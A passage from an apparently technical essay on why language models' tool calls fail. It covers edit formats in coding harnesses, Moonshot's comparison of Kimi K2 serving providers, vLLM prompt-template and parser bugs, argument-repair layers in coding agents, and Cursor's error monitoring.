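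Heule and Katz's report on the coding product Cursor, *Continually improving our agent harness*, independently supports the idea that models work best with the tool format they were trained on. They write that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to change, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Each model can use the other format, but it makes more mistakes and uses more reasoning tokens. Cursor therefore gives each model the format from its training. Heule and Katz publish no error rates for this comparison, but it agrees with the training experiments in which small models overfitted to one call format. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on Ronacher's post, asked whether independent harnesses such as Pi now need several edit tools as well.

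The claim that forgiving rewards caused the invented fields is much less secure, because Anthropic has not published its training setup. The repairs in Claude Code could be a response to errors that the models already made for some other reason. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.228~v2.1.229 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for a crash that occurred when a call gave a non-text value for a file path or command. Arguments of the wrong type therefore reach Claude Code too, and it did not repair all of them.

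Two of Ronacher's own observations also fit the hypothesis poorly. Removing old reasoning halved the failure rate, which the hypothesis does not explain. He also recalls that Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after Claude Code, adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools. OpenAI's models did not invent fields in Pi even though OpenAI had trained them on a different edit format, so specialisation alone is not enough to cause the problem.

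A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one in a harness that silently repairs bad calls and one in a harness that rejects them, and then give both an unfamiliar schema. Outsiders can't train Claude this way, but they could add an optional `replace_all` field to Pi's tool. If Ronacher's guess about the missing name is right, the model should use that field and invent fewer fields of its own.

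If the hypothesis is right, further reward training in a forgiving harness could improve a model's results in that harness while making it less reliable with other developers' tools.

### One model on many servers

A company that runs a model for customers also needs serving software, which turns each conversation into a prompt and the model's output into structured tool calls. Moonshot AI lets other companies serve its Kimi models, and users complained that tool calls worked much better with some providers than with others.

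Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares providers on 4,000 requests. It measures the share of calls that fit the schema and how closely a provider agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to call a tool. Agreement is scored as F1, which combines the share of the provider's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made. The table shows some November 2025 results for two versions of Kimi K2.

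| Server | Calls made (K2-0905) | Valid calls (K2-0905) | Agreement (K2-0905) | Valid calls (K2 Thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% | 87.2% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 72.4% | at least 80% | 95.7% |
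| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% | 84.6% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% | not listed |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% | not listed |

All these servers were supposed to run the same model, with about a trillion parameters, but the share of K2-0905 calls that broke the schema ranged from zero to 28%. If each call had a 76% chance of being valid, only 6% of ten-call tasks would finish without a rejected call.

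A server can return valid tool calls without making them at the right times. Every call that Groq's server returned was valid, but it often called a tool where Moonshot's did not, or the reverse. Some disagreement is expected because the model samples its words at random. When Moonshot repeated the K2-0905 test on its own service, the results matched only about 84% of the time.

On six of the servers in the full K2-0905 list, including vLLM, between 72% and 76% of calls were valid, compared with more than 96% on most of the others. Six unrelated faults are unlikely to produce such similar scores. A likelier cause is that these servers did not follow Moonshot's advice to every provider to enforce the schema during generation.

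The comparison has two weaknesses. Moonshot warns that some providers may have used incorrect versions, so the software may not be the only difference. Moonshot also competes with these companies for customers. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an Andon Labs evaluation in which tool calls were also much better on the official service.

Moonshot later extended its checks beyond tool calls. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the Kimi K2.6 model, many odd benchmark scores came from users choosing the wrong sampling settings, such as how much randomness to allow. The company now enforces the correct settings for its reasoning models. It still found widespread differences between its own service and other providers'.

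### Faults in the prompt and the parser

vLLM is a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces specific errors in the way it ran K2-0905, which makes it better evidence about software than the comparison of providers. In the first test, the model made only 248 tool calls in about 4,000 requests, and 218 were valid. Moonshot's service made 1,286 calls on the same test, all valid.

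Most of the missing calls occurred because the Kimi prompt lacked its final marker, which opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the formatting options that the model's files explicitly declared, and they did not declare the option that adds this marker. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

A second fault affected earlier turns that contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, and the prompt template printed that structure, including its brackets, before the call. The model received it as part of the conversation.

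The third fault was in the parser, which finds tool calls in the model's output. Kimi's format labels a search call `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because the conversation history contained labels in that style. The parser tried to split each label at the full stop, and discarded otherwise valid calls whose labels had none. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by rewriting the labels in the history before the model reads them.

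Moonshot corrected the model's prompt files without changing its parameters. The number of valid calls then rose from 218 to 1,007, but the share of calls that were valid fell from 88% to 76%. That share leaves out the calls that the broken prompt had prevented, so a developer who tracked only the share would have concluded that the repair had made the system worse.

The repaired system also matched Moonshot's service on when to call a tool 83.6% of the time, almost as often as repeated runs of that service matched each other. It still made 318 invalid calls. Some requested tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not apply to Kimi at the time. The service's perfect score therefore depends on both the model and the software, and size alone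 did not prevent a trillion-parameter model from requesting unavailable tools.

Cursor's developers met a similar problem when users switched models mid-conversation, because the earlier turns could include calls to tools that the new model did not have. Heule and Katz write that Cursor now tells the new model that it is taking over from another and steers it away from those tools.

When the serving software has no parser for a model's call format, no call gets through. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, describes voice agents that read the text of their calls aloud to customers. Models that reason before answering may need two parsers, one to separate the reasoning and one to extract the call. Wilson's company, LiveKit, sells a service that handles this parsing, and he gives no figures for how often the failure happens. Developers can check for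 it by sending a single request directly to the server and seeing whether the call arrives in structured form or as ordinary text.

These faults make it risky to attribute a ranking of locally run models to their size. Docker's *Which local model should I use for tool calling?* compared 21 models on a simulated shopping cart, scoring their choice of tools from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.607, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.793, with both compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Two 8B models tuned for function calling came last. A mismatched template or parser could explain either result, and the scores do not separate such faults from the models' own mistakes.

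### Repairing calls in coding tools

Some developers fix the calls instead of changing the model. Awais (2026), in *How did we make DeepSeek outperform Claude Opus 4.7?*, studied the logs of Command Code, a coding agent, and found the same four mistakes in DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models:

- an empty value for an optional field that the model should have left out;
- a list written as a string;
- an empty object where the schema required a list;
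- a single string where the schema required a list of strings.

Awais first tried correcting every call before checking it against the schema. This silently damaged files whose intended contents looked like JSON, because the software rewrote them too. The final version leaves valid calls untouched. If a call fails the check, the software repairs only the field that caused the failure and checks the call again. If the repair does not work, the software sends the model a readable error message.

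The order of the repairs also matters. If the model writes the string `'["a","b"]'`, the software must try to read it as a list before wrapping it in one. Otherwise it would produce a one-item list containing the whole string, which would pass the check but have the wrong contents.

These repairs cannot fix fields that are valid separately but not together. Command Code's file reader accepted a starting line and a number of lines only if both were given or both were omitted, but DeepSeek kept supplying just one. Awais made the function fill in the missing value and tell the model what it was, so that the model could correct a bad guess.

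Awais reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro then beat Claude Opus 4.7 "6/10 times" on internal tests. If that means ten comparisons, a model no better than its rival would win at least six about 38% of the time. Awais gives no error rates from before or after the repairs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Awais also suggests that the largest commercial models cope better because they were trained on so many formats, though Opus 4.8's trouble with Pi is a clear exception.

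Other projects have added the same repairs. In *agent*, a change to the code editor Zed, Wirth made the edit tool accept lists that arrive as strings. Another coding harness, oh-my-pi, wraps a single string in a list when the schema requires one, and it also restored strict mode for some Anthropic connections. These repeated repairs are reasonable evidence that the mistakes recur in practice, but they don't show how often.

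A harness can also accept an edit when the text to be replaced doesn't exactly match the file. Pi's standard tool requires an exact match, so one wrong space makes a well-formed call fail. *pi-extension-smart-edit* relaxes that rule for compressed models running on local computers. In its developer's test of a 4-bit version of Qwen 3.6, successful edits rose from 46% to 89%, and completed tasks from 40% to 80%. The test had ten runs with the extension and ten without, so the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. On another compressed version of the model, completed tasks rose from 10% to 20%, but fewer edits succeeded.

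Repairing a finished model's calls does not change the model, so none of these tools could cause the problem that Ronacher suspects. That problem could arise only if developers trained a model on the repaired results without penalising the original mistake.

### Counting errors in production

Unlike most such accounts, Cursor's explains how the company classifies errors. Heule and Katz treat any error of unknown cause as a bug in the harness. They sort the rest into categories such as invalid arguments, conflicts with the state of the user's files, outages at outside services, timeouts and user cancellations.

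An alert goes off when the rate of unknown errors for any tool passes a fixed limit. For known errors, the system compares the current rate with the usual rate for that tool and model, because models make mistakes at different rates. The cause of an error may still be unclear. For example, a search can time out because the tool is slow, the codebase is huge, or the model wrote an inefficient query.

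In one concentrated effort, Cursor's developers cut unexpected errors by about 90%. The company classifies these errors as faults in the harness, so the improvement does not show that the models became better at calling tools. Heule and Katz also write that every tool reached at least 99% reliability, and often 99.9%. They do not say whether those figures include known errors such as invalid arguments, or how many calls the figures are based on.

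Cursor reports that even errors the agent can correct matter in practice, because a failed call stays in the context and accumulated mistakes make the model's later decisions worse. This agrees with the experiments on self-conditioning, though Cursor's account does not separate the effect from the difficulty of the task.

Newer models did allow Cursor to remove parts of its harness. In late 2024, the harness showed the agent new code errors after every edit, enlarged file reads that were too short, and limited the number of tools the agent could call in one turn. Heule and Katz write that most of this early scaffolding is gone because the models became more capable. The company still spends weeks adapting the harness to each new model.

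Cursor also measures what happens after a successful call. It records how much of the agent's code remains in the project after set periods, and it uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether the work was satisfactory. These measures can reveal silent errors, such as a valid edit that inserts code the user soon deletes.
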